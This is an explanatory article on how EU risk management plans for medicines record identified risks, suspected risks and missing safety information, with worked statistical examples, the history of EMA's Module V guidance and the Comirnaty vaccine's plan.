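# Declaring potential risks and missing information in drug risk management plans, and whether AI releases could do the same

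## Why medicines are approved with gaps in the safety evidence

A company that applies to sell a medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan (RMP), which sets out the medicine's safety concerns, how the company will study them and how it will reduce the risks. Some of these concerns are established harms. Others are harms that the company has reason to suspect but cannot prove, or uses and groups of patients for which the medicine's safety is not yet known. The plan therefore records what the safety evidence did not cover on the day of approval and attaches follow-up work to each gap. RMPs exist because clinical trials cannot answer every question about a medicine's safety. Developers of AI models also release products that they have tested only in part, and a similar plan could make them declare what they have not tested. Whether it would suit them depends on how RMPs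 work for medicines.

### What a trial can miss

Regulators in the EU approve a medicine when they judge, on the evidence available at the time, that its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients it is meant to treat. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU. Its guideline on risk management plans, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017), acknowledges that some harms will come to light only after approval.

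Medicines are approved with gaps in the safety evidence largely because trials include too few patients to rule out rare harms. Suppose that a company has given a new medicine to 3,000 patients and that none of them suffered liver failure. (The figures here and in the next few paragraphs are invented for illustration.) A medicine that occasionally causes liver failure could still give this result. If the true rate is p, each patient has a 1 − p chance of avoiding liver failure, and all 3,000 avoid it with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is about e^(−3000p) for small p. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce no cases less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the cutoff is where 3000p = 3, which is a rate of 1 in 1,000. More generally, if there are no cases among n patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of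 three.

If none of 3,000 trial patients has liver failure, the company can fairly claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can say little about whether the rate is as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 patients is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. To raise the chance to 95%, the company would need about 30,000 patients. If a million people then took the medicine, about 100 would have liver failure, and the trials would probably have given no warning of it.

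A single case would prove little anyway, because people who take no medicine also fall ill. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 untreated patients has a heart attack over the length of a trial, and that the medicine doubles this risk. With 3,000 patients on the medicine and 3,000 on placebo, the company should expect about six heart attacks among those on the medicine and three among those on placebo. But if the medicine had no effect on heart attacks and nine occurred across the two groups, chance alone would put six or more in the treated group about a quarter of the time. The result would therefore be too weak to count as a finding, even though the medicine causes one extra heart attack for every 1,000 people treated.

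Only some of the 3,000 volunteers resemble any particular patient, so the evidence about that patient's risk is weaker. If 60 of them had severe kidney disease and none suffered a given harm, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 20 for patients with that disease. If 300 took the medicine for more than a year, and none developed a harm that takes a year to appear, the bound for that harm is about 1 in 100. The trial sets no bound for the people it excluded, often including pregnant women. Even these bounds are optimistic, because the rule of three assumes that investigators recognised and recorded every case and that later patients run the same risk as the volunteers did.

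Companies have to discuss these limits in the plan. EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2017) has separate headings for the exclusion criteria of the main trials, for the limits on what the trials could detect, and for groups that trials typically under-represent.

Requiring trials of 30,000 patients would make people with the disease wait years longer for a medicine that probably helps them, and a rare disease may not have 30,000 patients to enrol. Even a trial ten times as large would leave use in pregnancy and over ten years untested if it kept the same exclusion criteria and length. But when a medicine is approved with these gaps, the people who take it in its first years on the market bear the risk of harms the trials missed, often without knowing it. The EU's compromise is to approve medicines on the evidence available and require the company to write down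 what it does not know and follow it up.

### The plan and the people who handle it

The plan has seven parts. The third is named after pharmacovigilance, which means monitoring the safety of medicines, especially once they are on the market.

| Part | What the company puts in it |
|---|---|
| I. Product overview | The active substance, the approved or proposed uses, the dosage |
| II. Safety specification | The safety evidence, ending in the list of safety concerns |
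| III. Pharmacovigilance plan | How it will monitor or study each safety concern |
| IV. Plans for post-authorisation efficacy studies | Any studies, after approval, of how well the medicine works |
| V. Risk minimisation measures | Steps to reduce the risks, and ways to check that they succeed |
| VI. Summary | The safety concerns and the planned measures in brief |
| VII. Annexes | Study protocols, follow-up forms, a record of changes to the plan over time |

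The second part contains most of what matters for declaring gaps. The company reviews the disease and who has it, the laboratory and animal findings, the number of people who took the medicine in trials, the groups the trials left out, and any experience from countries where the medicine is already on sale. It uses this review to draw up the list of safety concerns, each of which belongs to one of three classes. An important identified risk is a harm that the evidence shows the medicine causes, serious enough to affect the balance of benefit and risk. An important potential risk is a harm that is suspected on some evidence but not confirmed, and that would affect the same balance if confirmed. Missing information is a gap in what is known about the medicine's safety for an expected use or group of patients, where there is reason to think safety may differ.

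Under these definitions, liver failure in the example above would not be listed merely because 3,000 patients are too few to rule it out. The company would need a reason to suspect it, such as liver damage in animals or cases with a related medicine. A rare harm that nobody has thought of cannot be listed, so the EU relies on general surveillance to catch it. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected reactions, and the reports go into a database called EudraVigilance, which regulators and companies monitor for patterns. The list covers only the doubts that somebody could already state at the time of approval, which a company can start investigating at once.

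The company writes the plan and keeps it up to date. The named person legally responsible for the company's safety monitoring must have reviewed and approved it, and under the format guidance EMA will not black out that person's name if somebody asks for the document. According to EMA's *Risk management plans*, a guidance page for companies, the company must submit a new version whenever EMA or a national regulator asks for one. It must also do so whenever it changes how it manages risk, in particular because new information may shift the balance of benefit and risk or because its safety work has reached an important milestone. Only one approved version exists at a time.

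EMA handles the risk management plans of medicines that go through the central procedure, which leads to a single approval for the whole European Union. It assesses them through its drug safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), whose members include patients and health professionals. EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* (2026) lists risk management plans first among the committee's key processes. A different EMA committee gives the opinion on whether to approve a medicine, and the European Commission decides. National regulators do this work for medicines sold under national approvals, and any of them can demand a plan when it is concerned about a risk.

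Assessors use the checklist in EMA's format guidance to check whether the company has included suitable entries for the unstudied parts of the target population, and whether it has considered how the size and exclusion criteria of its trials limit the evidence. They can notice omissions by comparing the company's list with the trial protocol, which states who could not take part. Outsiders have had the same chance only since 20 October 2023, when EMA began publishing the main body and two of the annexes of the plan for every centrally approved medicine, covering both first versions and updates. Before then, it published a summary of most plans.

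### From the first plans to the current rules

The design came from ICH E2E, an international guideline on planning pharmacovigilance dated November 2004. It was produced by the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and the drug industry agree common technical standards. The guideline introduced the safety specification, the pharmacovigilance plan and the three classes of concern. In 2005 the EU adopted these in its own guideline on risk management systems and added a part on reducing the risks.

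Also in 2005, the European Commission opened a review of the whole pharmacovigilance system, mainly to reduce the toll of adverse drug reactions. The results took five years, according to a short history in *Risk Management Plans* (Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues, 2022), written from inside the drug company Janssen. In December 2010 the EU adopted Directive 2010/84/EU and Regulation 1235/2010, which amended its two basic laws on medicines and made the plan a standard part of new applications. Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 added the details in June 2012. New guidelines, called good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP), then replaced those in a rulebook called Volume 9A. Module V of the GVP covers risk management plans. In it, EMA uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for guidance on how to meet them.

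EMA has revised Module V twice. Revision 1, in 2014, mostly tidied the terms. Revision 2, which took effect on 31 March 2017, narrowed what belongs on the list. Esslinger and colleagues say that the earlier guidance had often led to long lists, with many entries that called for no active work. Their view is not neutral, because companies have an interest in shorter lists. But EMA had its own reasons for the revision, and its summary of changes lists a clearer focus for the three classes first.

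Companies still follow Revision 2, although the law it is based on has since changed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended the 2012 regulation and has applied since 12 February 2026, apart from two provisions that took effect earlier. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Pharmacovigilance legislative framework* calls it the first substantive amendment to the pharmacovigilance framework since 2012. It changes little directly for risk management plans because it does not amend Articles 30 to 33, the parts of the 2012 regulation that Module V cites as its basis. Most of the new text concerns audits, subcontractors and the handling of safety signals.

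One amendment changes how listed gaps are followed up. Regulators can require a company to run and pay for an observational safety study of a marketed medicine. The company must now enter the study's protocol in EMA's electronic register before it starts collecting data, and add an abstract of the results within a month of finishing the final report. Readers of the register can then compare the question the company set out to answer with the one it answered.

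Revision 3 of Module V has been delayed. In the talk *Update on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)*, Bahri (2024), an EMA official, promised industry representatives a public consultation in 2025, together with a new template for the plan. The revision was also to incorporate EMA's separate guideline on following up advanced therapies (medicines based on genes, cells or tissues). Bahri (2025), in *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)*, moved the date to the second quarter of 2026. PRAC put the revision on its work plan in January 2026, as a task shared with the Committee for Advanced Therapies. But on 27 August 2026, EMA's web page for the guidelines, *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, listed no document under public consultation. It seems more likely that the date had slipped again than that a short consultation had already closed.

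A separate reform of EU pharmaceutical law could have a larger effect. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a new directive and a new regulation to replace the two basic laws, and in November 2024 Bahri told industry that EMA had to plan its guideline updates around them. Under the Commission's proposal, companies applying to sell generics and biosimilars (copies of chemical and of biological medicines) would no longer have to submit a plan if the original medicine is still authorised and needs only routine risk minimisation measures. Medicines with a new active substance would still need a plan. The exemption would therefore remove many plans but few original entries, because the maker of a generic already has to copy the original medicine's safety concerns into its own plan or justify any difference.

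## How a suspected harm is listed as an important potential risk

Before a company lists a harm as an important potential risk, it needs grounds to suspect that its medicine causes the harm, and it has to judge how much the harm would matter if confirmed. The working instructions are in EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan* (2018), an updated version of the format guidance that accompanies Module V.

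### Where suspicions come from

Some suspicions come from animal studies. A harm seen in animals may also occur in people even if no trial volunteer suffered it, because the trials may have been too small or too short. If a medicine causes tumours in animals at doses comparable to those patients will take, and the trials ended too early to show whether patients develop cancer, EMA tells the company to consider listing new cancers as a potential risk.

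Trial results can also suggest a harm without proving it, as in the earlier example of six heart attacks on the medicine against three on placebo. Such a result may be inconclusive because there were too few events or because the comparison group had an unexpected rate. If the people on placebo had unusually few heart attacks, the medicine will look worse than it is. The company therefore has to describe the illnesses patients would be likely to have without the medicine. Men with prostate cancer, for instance, are mostly over 50 and have a raised risk of heart attack whatever they take.

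If the medicine is already on sale outside the EU, doctors and patients there may have reported harms. Investigators call a possible new link between a medicine and a harm a signal. If they examine a signal and can neither confirm nor refute it, the harm counts as a potential risk.

Related medicines can also give a company reason to suspect a harm. In EMA's example, a related medicine lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart muscle takes to contract and reset. A long QT interval can lead to torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Even if nobody developed this rhythm in the trials of the new medicine, the company should list it as an important potential risk.

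EMA wants a suspicion to rest on more than theoretical considerations, but some of its examples require less. In one, a company should list abuse as a risk if the way a medicine acts in the body makes abuse possible and abuse could lead to addiction or death, even though nobody has yet abused the medicine. In another, EMA accepts "theoretical considerations" among the possible grounds for suspecting that long-term use damages hearing. A plausible mechanism seems to be enough, at least when the harm would be grave.

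### What the company asks about each suspicion

An entry has to describe harm to a patient, which EMA calls an undesirable clinical outcome. An abnormal laboratory result usually suggests such an outcome but isn't one itself. For example, if a medicine lowers the number of white blood cells that fight infection, the company can list "serious infections" as a potential risk before it has good evidence that patients get them.

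EMA prefers entries that name a clinical outcome rather than only the circumstances of use, such as "severe bleeding [in off-label paediatric use]" instead of "off-label use in children". Esslinger and colleagues report that Janssen removed "medication error" from its lists on these grounds, since other entries already covered the clinical consequences. Naming an outcome such as severe bleeding also makes it easier to find out whether the drug causes it, because researchers can compare how often it occurs in treated and untreated children.

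The company also has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to suspect that the medicine causes the harm, but not strong enough to prove it. If a well-designed randomised trial finds more cases on the medicine than on placebo, EMA would generally treat the harm as an identified risk rather than a potential one. Evidence for a potential risk can range from a harm seen only in animals to a trial result that narrowly fails to convince.

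To decide whether the risk is important, the company assumes that the suspicion is true and asks whether the harm would change the balance of benefit and risk. EMA tells it to consider how serious the harm is (whether it kills or disables, for example), how severe it is and how often it occurs. The answer depends on the disease and the patients. Reversible hair loss is a minor matter in a medicine for a life-threatening cancer, and permanent loss of fertility is not an important risk if almost all the patients are over 60.

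Frequency is hard to judge here, because nobody knows how often an unconfirmed harm occurs. In the earlier example, where none of the 3,000 patients had liver failure, 100,000 users could have anywhere from no cases to about 100. EMA does not specify which rate to assume, and a company that assumes the highest rate compatible with its trials will classify many more risks as important than one that assumes a rate of 1 in a million.

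The  test was more concrete in the draft of Module V that EMA released for consultation in 2016. A potential risk counted as important if confirming it would lead doctors to reduce the dose or monitor some patients more often. If monitoring would stay the same, the risk would not usually count. In a response published in EMA's *Comments received from public consultation on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017), AESGP, a trade association for makers of self-medication products, wanted to count only risks that would call for additional measures, which go beyond routine ones such as warnings in the product information. It argued that routine measures apply to every risk.

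EMA dropped the whole passage and kept the question about the balance of benefit and risk. This avoided the industry's narrower test, which could have excluded a grave harm that doctors can manage by following a warning. But it also removed the part that outsiders could most easily have checked, since two doctors are more likely to agree on whether a harm calls for extra blood tests than on whether it changes the balance of benefit and risk.

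### Overdose, error and other situations of use

EMA also directs companies to situations in which a medicine may do harm that ordinary use in a trial would not reveal. These include overdose, medication error, off-label use (use outside the terms of the approval), interactions with other medicines, and pregnancy. Considering these situations helps a company find suspected harms, and the company discusses them among its risks when they lead to a risk. Any harm found this way must still pass the same tests.

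Overdose matters most when a dangerous dose is not far above the usual one, or when the patients are more likely than others to take too much. The company's review of the disease can reveal that patients have this higher risk. EMA notes, for example, that people with psoriasis have a raised risk of depression and suicidal behaviour. The maker of a psoriasis medicine that is dangerous in large amounts would have good reason to consider deliberate overdose. Under a separate heading on illegal misuse, the company discusses whether people might take the medicine recreationally or use it to facilitate an assault. If they might, it can propose limits such as smaller packs or a special prescription.

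An error or an interaction can have the effect of an overdose. A patient might take a weekly tablet every day, or a second medicine might slow the body's removal of the first. In either case, the company would list the harm from too high a dose, if that harm is important.

Off-label use needs an entry when doctors are likely to prescribe the medicine outside its approval and this could cause a specific harm that the list does not already cover. In one of EMA's examples, a medicine is approved only for adults, and the disease it treats is very rare in children. Children with the disease have no safe and effective treatment, so doctors are likely to try the adult medicine. The company should consider listing the possible harm to children, and may have to study it in children even though the approval does not cover them.

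If women of childbearing age will take the medicine, the company must report what its studies found about reproduction and the developing fetus. Birth defects in animals could make birth defects a potential risk. If there is no sign of harm, use in pregnancy may still belong under missing information because too little is known about it. Esslinger and colleagues report that Janssen moved "exposure during pregnancy" to missing information because it had no evidence of harm to mothers or infants.

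### Giving reasons for leaving a risk out

A company that leaves an identified or potential risk off the list has to give its reasons. The template groups the reasons that EMA expects to see:

- The harm has little effect on patients compared with the disease.
- The harm may be serious, but it is rare enough to accept given how severe the disease is.
- The harm is well known, doctors already follow the advice in the product information, and ordinary reporting is enough to monitor it.
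- The harm is known and does not affect the balance of benefit and risk.
- The company has some other reason for considering the risk unimportant.

Severe allergic reactions can fall under the third of these headings, because health professionals are often prepared for them. The company should support its classification with information on how serious or frequent the harm is. If it relies on standard practice, it should show that doctors follow that practice in every EU country where the medicine is already approved.

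The company should not change this section after regulators approve the first plan. Later readers can then see which risks the company knew about and why it thought them unimportant, even if it has since changed its mind. If EMA has published the first plan for a centrally approved medicine, anyone can compare the company's original judgment with its later one.

A company must also give reasons if it believes its product does not share a harm known from related medicines. ICH E2E, the 2004 guideline behind the plan's design, tells companies to identify the risks believed to be common to a class of medicines. Under EMA's guidance, a class effect counts as evidence for suspecting a harm if it is plausible for the new medicine.

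A persuasive case for leaving a suspected harm off the list might be evidence that the harm comes from a breakdown product the new medicine does not form. The absence of cases in the trials is much weaker evidence, and in EMA's example it is not enough to keep the dangerous heart rhythm off the list.

A company can leave an animal finding off the list if it considers the finding irrelevant to humans. It briefly explains why in the part of the plan on non-clinical studies, and EMA does not expect it to mention the finding again among the risks. Someone who reads only the section on rejected risks could therefore miss the finding.

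### An invented drug with three suspicions

The drug and figures in this example are invented. A company has developed a daily tablet to prevent migraine. It has given the tablet to 3,000 people and a placebo to another 3,000.

In dogs, the drug damaged the liver at blood levels close to those in patients. In the trials, nine people on the tablet and four on placebo had blood tests that pointed to liver damage. All recovered. If the tablet had no effect on the liver, nine or more of the 13 cases would fall in the treated group by chance about 13% of the time. The trial results are weak evidence by themselves, but together with the dog study they give the company reason to suspect the drug.

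The company calls the suspected harm "severe liver injury" because an abnormal blood test is not a clinical outcome. It then considers what would follow if the harm were real. Migraine is disabling but does not kill, and patients have other preventive medicines. If the tablet severely injured the liver of even 1 in 5,000 users, regulators would probably require regular blood tests or restrict the tablet to patients for whom other medicines had not worked. The company therefore lists severe liver injury as an important potential risk.

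The company leaves dry mouth off its list of important potential risks and records it among the risks with minimal clinical impact. Forty people on the tablet and 30 on placebo complained of dry mouth, so the drug may well be the cause. But the symptom was mild and went away when people stopped taking the tablet. If the link were proven, the company would add a line to the leaflet, and the advice on who should take the drug would stay the same.

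Male rats on the drug also developed kidney tumours, which sounds like the most serious of the three findings. The company says this happened because the drug binds to alpha-2u-globulin, a real protein that male rats make in large amounts and people do not. The bound protein builds up in the kidney and damages it, and tumours follow. As evidence, the company shows that the protein was deposited in the rats' kidneys, that female rats and mice had no tumours at the same doses, and that the drug does not damage DNA. If the assessors accept the explanation, the company does not have to list kidney tumours.

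Even with the same evidence from the dogs and the blood tests, the company could leave the liver injury off the list of important potential risks if the tablet treated a different disease. For a cancer that kills most patients within a year, it could argue that a rare liver injury, however serious, is an acceptable risk of treatment.

### What the test can miss, and who applies it

The test starts from a suspicion, so its result depends on how hard somebody has looked for harm. A company that runs smaller trials will see fewer imbalances to explain. The first medicine in a class has no earlier medicines whose harms could serve as a warning, even though doctors have the least experience with that kind of medicine.

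Part of EMA's answer is to set out in advance where companies must look for potential risks. The plan normally covers the effects of single and repeated doses in animals, damage to reproduction and DNA, cancer, and effects on the heart and nervous system. In a full application, a company that has done no such studies of its own must present relevant published data. But for harms that a company's trials were unlikely to detect, the template supplies a stock sentence with a set of options. A company can fill it in without thinking much about its own medicine, and the sentence does not commit the company to any study.

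Companies can later add a harm to the list that nobody suspected at approval, because EMA requires them to keep monitoring safety and updating the plan. But they can do so only after enough patients have suffered the harm for somebody to notice it.

The company is also the first to judge which risks are important. *EMA releases the revised Good Pharmacovigilance Practices Module V* (von Bruchhausen, 2017) describes determining the safety concerns as an intrinsic challenge of these plans. Revision 2 clarified the definitions, but Esslinger and colleagues say it still leaves consistent application largely up to companies. Janssen wrote its own decision charts to help its teams apply the guideline consistently.

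Different companies can still reach different lists. EMA's format guidance has a rule for makers of generics when approved plans for the same active substance differ, and regulators asked Janssen to align some of its lists with those of other medicines in the same class. Some of these differences probably reflect when companies wrote their plans and what evidence they had then. But they make it hard to assume that all competent readers of the data would agree on which risks are "important".

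A company has a reason to list few potential risks, since listing one usually leads to further work and makes a doubt about the drug public. Esslinger and colleagues also make a reasonable case for a short list in their criticism of the older plans. General surveillance can still detect a harm that the company leaves off, but the company has no duty under the plan to investigate it.

The assessor is the main check on the company's judgement. Besides covering unstudied patients, EMA's checklist includes questions on whether important issues have gone undiscussed and whether the list reflects the medicine's safety concerns. Written reasons help the assessor when the company has named a risk and dismissed it, but if the company never wrote a suspicion down, the assessor has to go back to the study results to find it.

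## How an untested population or use is listed as missing information

If hardly anyone over 75 took a medicine in its trials, the company may have to list that gap as missing information, even if it suspects no particular harm in people of that age. It cannot list a potential risk without a harm to name. The company finds such gaps by comparing the people who took the medicine in trials with the people who will take it after approval.

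### Who took the medicine in the trials

In its format guidance, EMA asks for tables counting everyone who took the medicine in the company's trials, broken down by length of treatment, by age and sex, by dose and, where it matters, by ethnic origin. The company normally pools its trials, and it adds separate figures for each disease the medicine treats.

For the invented migraine tablet described earlier, which 3,000 people took in trials, the table for length of treatment might look like this:

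| Length of treatment | Patients | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 200 | 8 |
| 1 to under 3 months | 700 | 140 |
| 3 to under 6 months | 1,700 | 708 |
| 6 months or more | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,256 |

The company gives both columns because a total in patient-years can mislead. Treating 14,400 people for a month each gives 1,200 patient-years, as does treating 1,200 people for a year each, but only the year-long treatment could reveal a harm that takes ten months to appear. People often take a preventive migraine medicine for a long time, but only 400 of the 3,000 volunteers took this one for six months or more, so the company would have to consider long-term use as a gap.

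EMA suggests narrow age bands, such as 65 to 74, 75 to 84, and 85 and over for older people, because a single group of "over 65s" could consist almost entirely of people aged 66. Its bands for children run from premature newborns to adolescents.

Even narrow bands leave a weakness, because each table covers only one or two characteristics. Suppose 300 people took the highest dose and 120 people were over 75. A reader could not tell from these figures whether anyone over 75 had taken the highest dose.

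### Who the trials left out

The company also goes through the important exclusion criteria of its main trials. For each one, it gives the reason for the exclusion and states whether it will list the excluded group as missing information. If not, it has to explain why.

Exclusion criteria don't account for everyone who is absent. A trial run in hospitals may enrol few of the patients whom family doctors treat, even if its rules would have admitted them. EMA therefore asks for another table, on groups that trials often miss:

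- pregnant women and breastfeeding women
- people with kidney, liver or heart disease, or with a weakened immune system
- people whose illness is more or less severe than the trials allowed
- people of other ethnic origins, or with gene variants that affect how the medicine works

For each group, the company enters the number of people and their total time on treatment, or a standard phrase stating that the trials did not include the group. It should also give the severity of kidney, liver or heart disease if it can, because 200 patients with mild kidney disease provide little evidence about severe kidney disease.

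The company has to discuss how these absences affect predictions of the medicine's safety in ordinary use. But it can record that a group was absent without adding that group to the list of safety concerns.

### The test for listing a gap

Since 2017, a gap has had to pass a test in Module V before it goes on the list. Under the guideline from EMA, a company should list an untested group or use as missing information if:

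- doctors are likely to use the medicine in that way or for those patients, within the approved use
- there is a scientific reason to suspect that the medicine's safety differs there
- the existing information is too thin to settle the question.

Missing information covers only a drug's approved uses. If the product information tells doctors not to treat people with severe kidney disease, treating them is off-label, and the lack of data on them no longer counts as missing information. The company may still have to list a specific harm as a potential risk if doctors are likely to treat these patients anyway. A company can therefore shorten its list of missing information by accepting a narrower approval, though it then loses those patients as customers.

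The scientific reason can come from how the body handles the medicine or how the medicine works. In the entry, the company describes any evidence that safety may differ, then the harm it expects or, if it can't define one, the group that needs further study. If evidence already links use in an excluded group to a particular harm, the company should list that harm as an important risk.

A single doubt can lead to two entries. In EMA's example of suspected hearing damage, the company lists the damage as a potential risk. It also lists long-term use as missing information, because few people have taken the medicine for long.

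EMA does not set a minimum number of patients for the information to count as sufficient. The number needed depends on the question. A dozen people with kidney disease may be enough to show whether a drug builds up in their blood, but ruling out a rare harm takes far more.

The format guidance is looser than Module V. It also allows a company to list a gap when something other than the scientific reason in Module V warrants further data. In its example, regulators approved a medicine for adults, then extended the approval to children based on a small study in children and the adult results. There is no specific worry about children, but nobody has studied them over the long term. EMA says the company may list long-term safety in children as missing information. A company that wants a shorter list can cite Module V's stricter wording against an assessor who uses this example to ask for more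 data.

### Kidney disease and two different drugs

In EMA's example, a medicine's trials excluded people with severe kidney disease, but its approval does not. If the body may handle the medicine differently in these patients, the company should list "use in patients with renal impairment" as missing information. A medicine with the same gap in its trials but no such concern may not need this entry.

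How much poor kidney function changes the body's handling of a drug depends largely on how much of the drug the kidneys normally remove. Suppose healthy kidneys account for a fraction f of the drug's removal and the liver for the rest. If a patient's kidneys work at a fraction k of their normal rate and the liver works normally, the body removes the drug at 1 − f(1 − k) times the usual rate. At a fixed dose, the average blood level is inversely proportional to the rate of removal, so it is 1 / (1 − f(1 − k)) times the usual level.

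If a patient's kidneys work at 20% of normal and normally account for 90% of a drug's removal, the removal rate falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28% of normal. The blood level is then about 3.6 times as high, so a standard dose acts like an overdose. If the kidneys normally account for only 5% of removal, the rate falls to 96% of normal and the blood level rises by about 4%.

The company would list the gap for the drug that the kidneys clear. For the other drug, it could answer "no" when asked whether the exclusion criterion is missing information, and give the 4% figure as its reason. Janssen used this reasoning when it reviewed its older lists, and removed severe kidney or liver disease where the affected organ did little to clear the medicine.

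The 4% figure depends on the liver working normally, but severe kidney disease can also slow the liver's breakdown of some drugs. A medicine might also harm the kidneys directly, for example by reducing their blood supply. EMA accepts how a medicine works as a reason to expect a difference, so a company should not rely on the blood level alone.

### How the definition narrowed

Before 2017, a lack of data could be enough for a population or use to be listed as missing information. The first version of Module V, which EMA issued in 2012, defined missing information as safety information that was unavailable when the company submitted the plan and whose absence limited predictions about the drug's safety once it was on the market. Only "important" missing information counted as a safety concern. In Revision 1 (2014), EMA dropped "important" from that category and instead required that a gap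 "could be clinically significant".

The change is easiest to see with the drug that the kidneys barely clear:

| Version | What counted as missing information | Would severe kidney disease count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Unavailable safety information that limits prediction | Yes, and the company would list it if important |
| 2014 | A gap in knowledge that could be clinically significant | Probably |
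| 2017 | A gap about an expected use or group, where there is reason to think safety may differ | No, unless there is another reason for concern |

Both older versions gave patients with severe kidney disease as an example of an unstudied population, and neither definition required a reason to expect the drug's safety to differ in that population. The phrase "could be clinically significant" excludes little, since almost any untested group could react badly.

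EMA proposed the narrowing itself. In February 2016, it opened the consultation on Revision 2 with the announcement *Improving patient safety through more proactive risk management* (2016), which described filling gaps in knowledge as part of risk management. The draft already tied missing information about unstudied populations to an expected difference in safety. After the consultation, EMA added an explicit statement that an absence of data is not automatically a safety concern.

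During the consultation, EMA asked whether companies should prepare a focused list or one that fully matched the periodic safety update report, a company's regular review of all the evidence on a marketed medicine's benefits and risks. AEFI, a Spanish association of industry pharmacists, and AESGP, the self-medication trade body, both preferred a focused list in responses that EMA published. AESGP also hoped that clearer definitions would help companies outside the EU, where some regulators use the EU plan and ask for entries that neither the company nor EMA thinks necessary.

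AESGP argued that the new definitions only restated what EMA had always meant. That is hard to reconcile with the 2012 wording, under which unavailable information counted as missing information even when there was no reason to expect a difference in safety.

Von Bruchhausen and Schirp, who both worked for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, reported that companies had also asked EMA when a gap was relevant enough to list. The two welcomed Revision 2 because they hoped it would stop plans from overwhelming readers with information available elsewhere. Companies stood to gain from shorter lists, but individuals and representatives of national healthcare systems also commented in the consultation, so the debate was not solely an industry campaign.

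### A short list or a complete one

A short list makes it easier to focus on the gaps that matter most. Most trials leave out pregnant women and people with severe kidney or liver disease. If companies had to list every such group, the lists for very different medicines would look much alike, and readers would learn little about any one medicine. Companies might also run studies that are unlikely to find anything. The 4% rise in blood level is a poor reason to spend years following patients with kidney disease when the same money could pay for a study of long-term use.

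The main argument for listing every untested population or use is that a company must know something about a medicine before it can give a reason to expect a difference. Requiring such a reason can therefore produce a short list for a new kind of medicine about which little is known, as it can with potential risks.

A short list is also ambiguous on its own. If it doesn't mention people with liver disease, a reader can't tell whether they took the medicine safely in trials, whether the trials excluded them and the company saw no reason for concern, or whether the company overlooked them. A complete list would distinguish these cases.

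EMA's rules partly reconcile the two aims. The company records the untested groups in its tables and takes on follow-up work only for the gaps that pass the test. This seems better than one long list, provided that people can read the tables and that the company's reasons for leaving gaps off the list of missing information are specific to the medicine. Lists became shorter after 2017, which makes the tables more important.

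### Where to find a gap that is not on the list

The safety specification is the best place to look for untested groups. It contains the exposure figures, the groups that trials often miss, and the company's reasons for not listing an excluded group as missing information. EMA now publishes it for centrally approved medicines, and did so earlier for authorised COVID-19 vaccines. The plan's summary is less useful because it covers only the gaps that the company listed.

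If EMA has not published a plan, a reader can ask for it. Under the format guidance, EMA does not normally treat pooled exposure figures as commercially confidential, so it should release them. But the figures may be old, because the company has to update the trial figures only when it has significant new trial data.

The periodic safety update report can also discuss concerns that are not in the plan. EMA said in its consultation that a plan's list might become a subset of the concerns in that report. EMA sometimes publishes these reports. EMA's *Comirnaty* contains the first periodic report on that COVID-19 vaccine, covering December 2020 to June 2021, and PRAC's assessment of it.

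The product information is more useful to a doctor who has to treat a patient now. It may state that there are no data for a certain group, or advise a lower dose, but a warning to doctors does not oblige the company to investigate.

### The first list for Comirnaty

BioNTech and Pfizer developed the vaccine Comirnaty in less than a year. About 22,000 people received it in the main trial. When the EU approved it on 21 December 2020, the trial had followed the typical volunteer for about two months after the second dose. The *BNT162b2 Risk Management Plan* (2020), named after the vaccine's development code, is dated 20 December.

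That plan listed one important identified risk, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), one important potential risk, and six items of missing information. The potential risk and all six items of missing information were still listed in November 2022, in the *BNT162b2 + BNT162b2 BA.1 + BNT162b2 BA.4-5 Risk Management Plan* (2022), which also covered versions of the vaccine for newer variants.

| Entry | Why the question was open | What happened later |
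|---|---|---|
| Potential risk: vaccine-associated enhanced disease | A few earlier vaccines against other viruses had made later infections worse | Mass vaccination produced no sign of it |
| Missing information: use in pregnancy and while breastfeeding | The main trial excluded these women | Largely answered for pregnancy |
| Missing information: use in immunocompromised patients | The main trial excluded them, and their immune systems may respond differently | Still listed in November 2022 |
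| Missing information: use in frail patients with other illnesses | Trial volunteers with long-term illnesses had to be in stable health | Still listed in November 2022 |
| Missing information: use in patients with autoimmune or inflammatory disorders | A vaccine stimulates the immune system, which might worsen these disorders | Still listed in a later Swiss summary |
| Missing information: interaction with other vaccines | The main trial did not test vaccines given together | Answered in part, for flu vaccines |
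| Missing information: long-term safety | Volunteers had been followed for only a few months | Still listed in a later Swiss summary |

The pregnancy entry shows that a gap can stay on the list after much of the evidence is available. In January 2022, EMA's COVID-19 task force reviewed studies of about 65,000 pregnancies and found no sign that mRNA vaccines such as Comirnaty increased complications. The combined entry for pregnancy and breastfeeding was still listed ten months later. A British trial published in 2021 gave COVID-19 and flu vaccines together to several hundred adults and found no safety concern, but it could not establish whether every other vaccine is safe to give with a COVID-19 vaccine.

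Pfizer's *Swiss Summary RMP* for the later JN.1 version of the vaccine still has entries for two harder questions, autoimmune or inflammatory disorders and long-term safety. The long-term safety entry is hard to close because it doesn't specify a harm to look for or a period after which the evidence would be sufficient.

The first list did not include myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, or pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Reports of both emerged once millions of people had received the vaccine, with myocarditis most common in young men after the second dose. In July 2021, PRAC concluded that the vaccine could cause both conditions in very rare cases. Pfizer's *Comirnaty (COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine) Risk Management Plan* (2021), signed off that September, used a separate data cut-off of 18 June 2021 for the two conditions. By November 2022 they were the only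 important identified risks on the list, which no longer included anaphylaxis.

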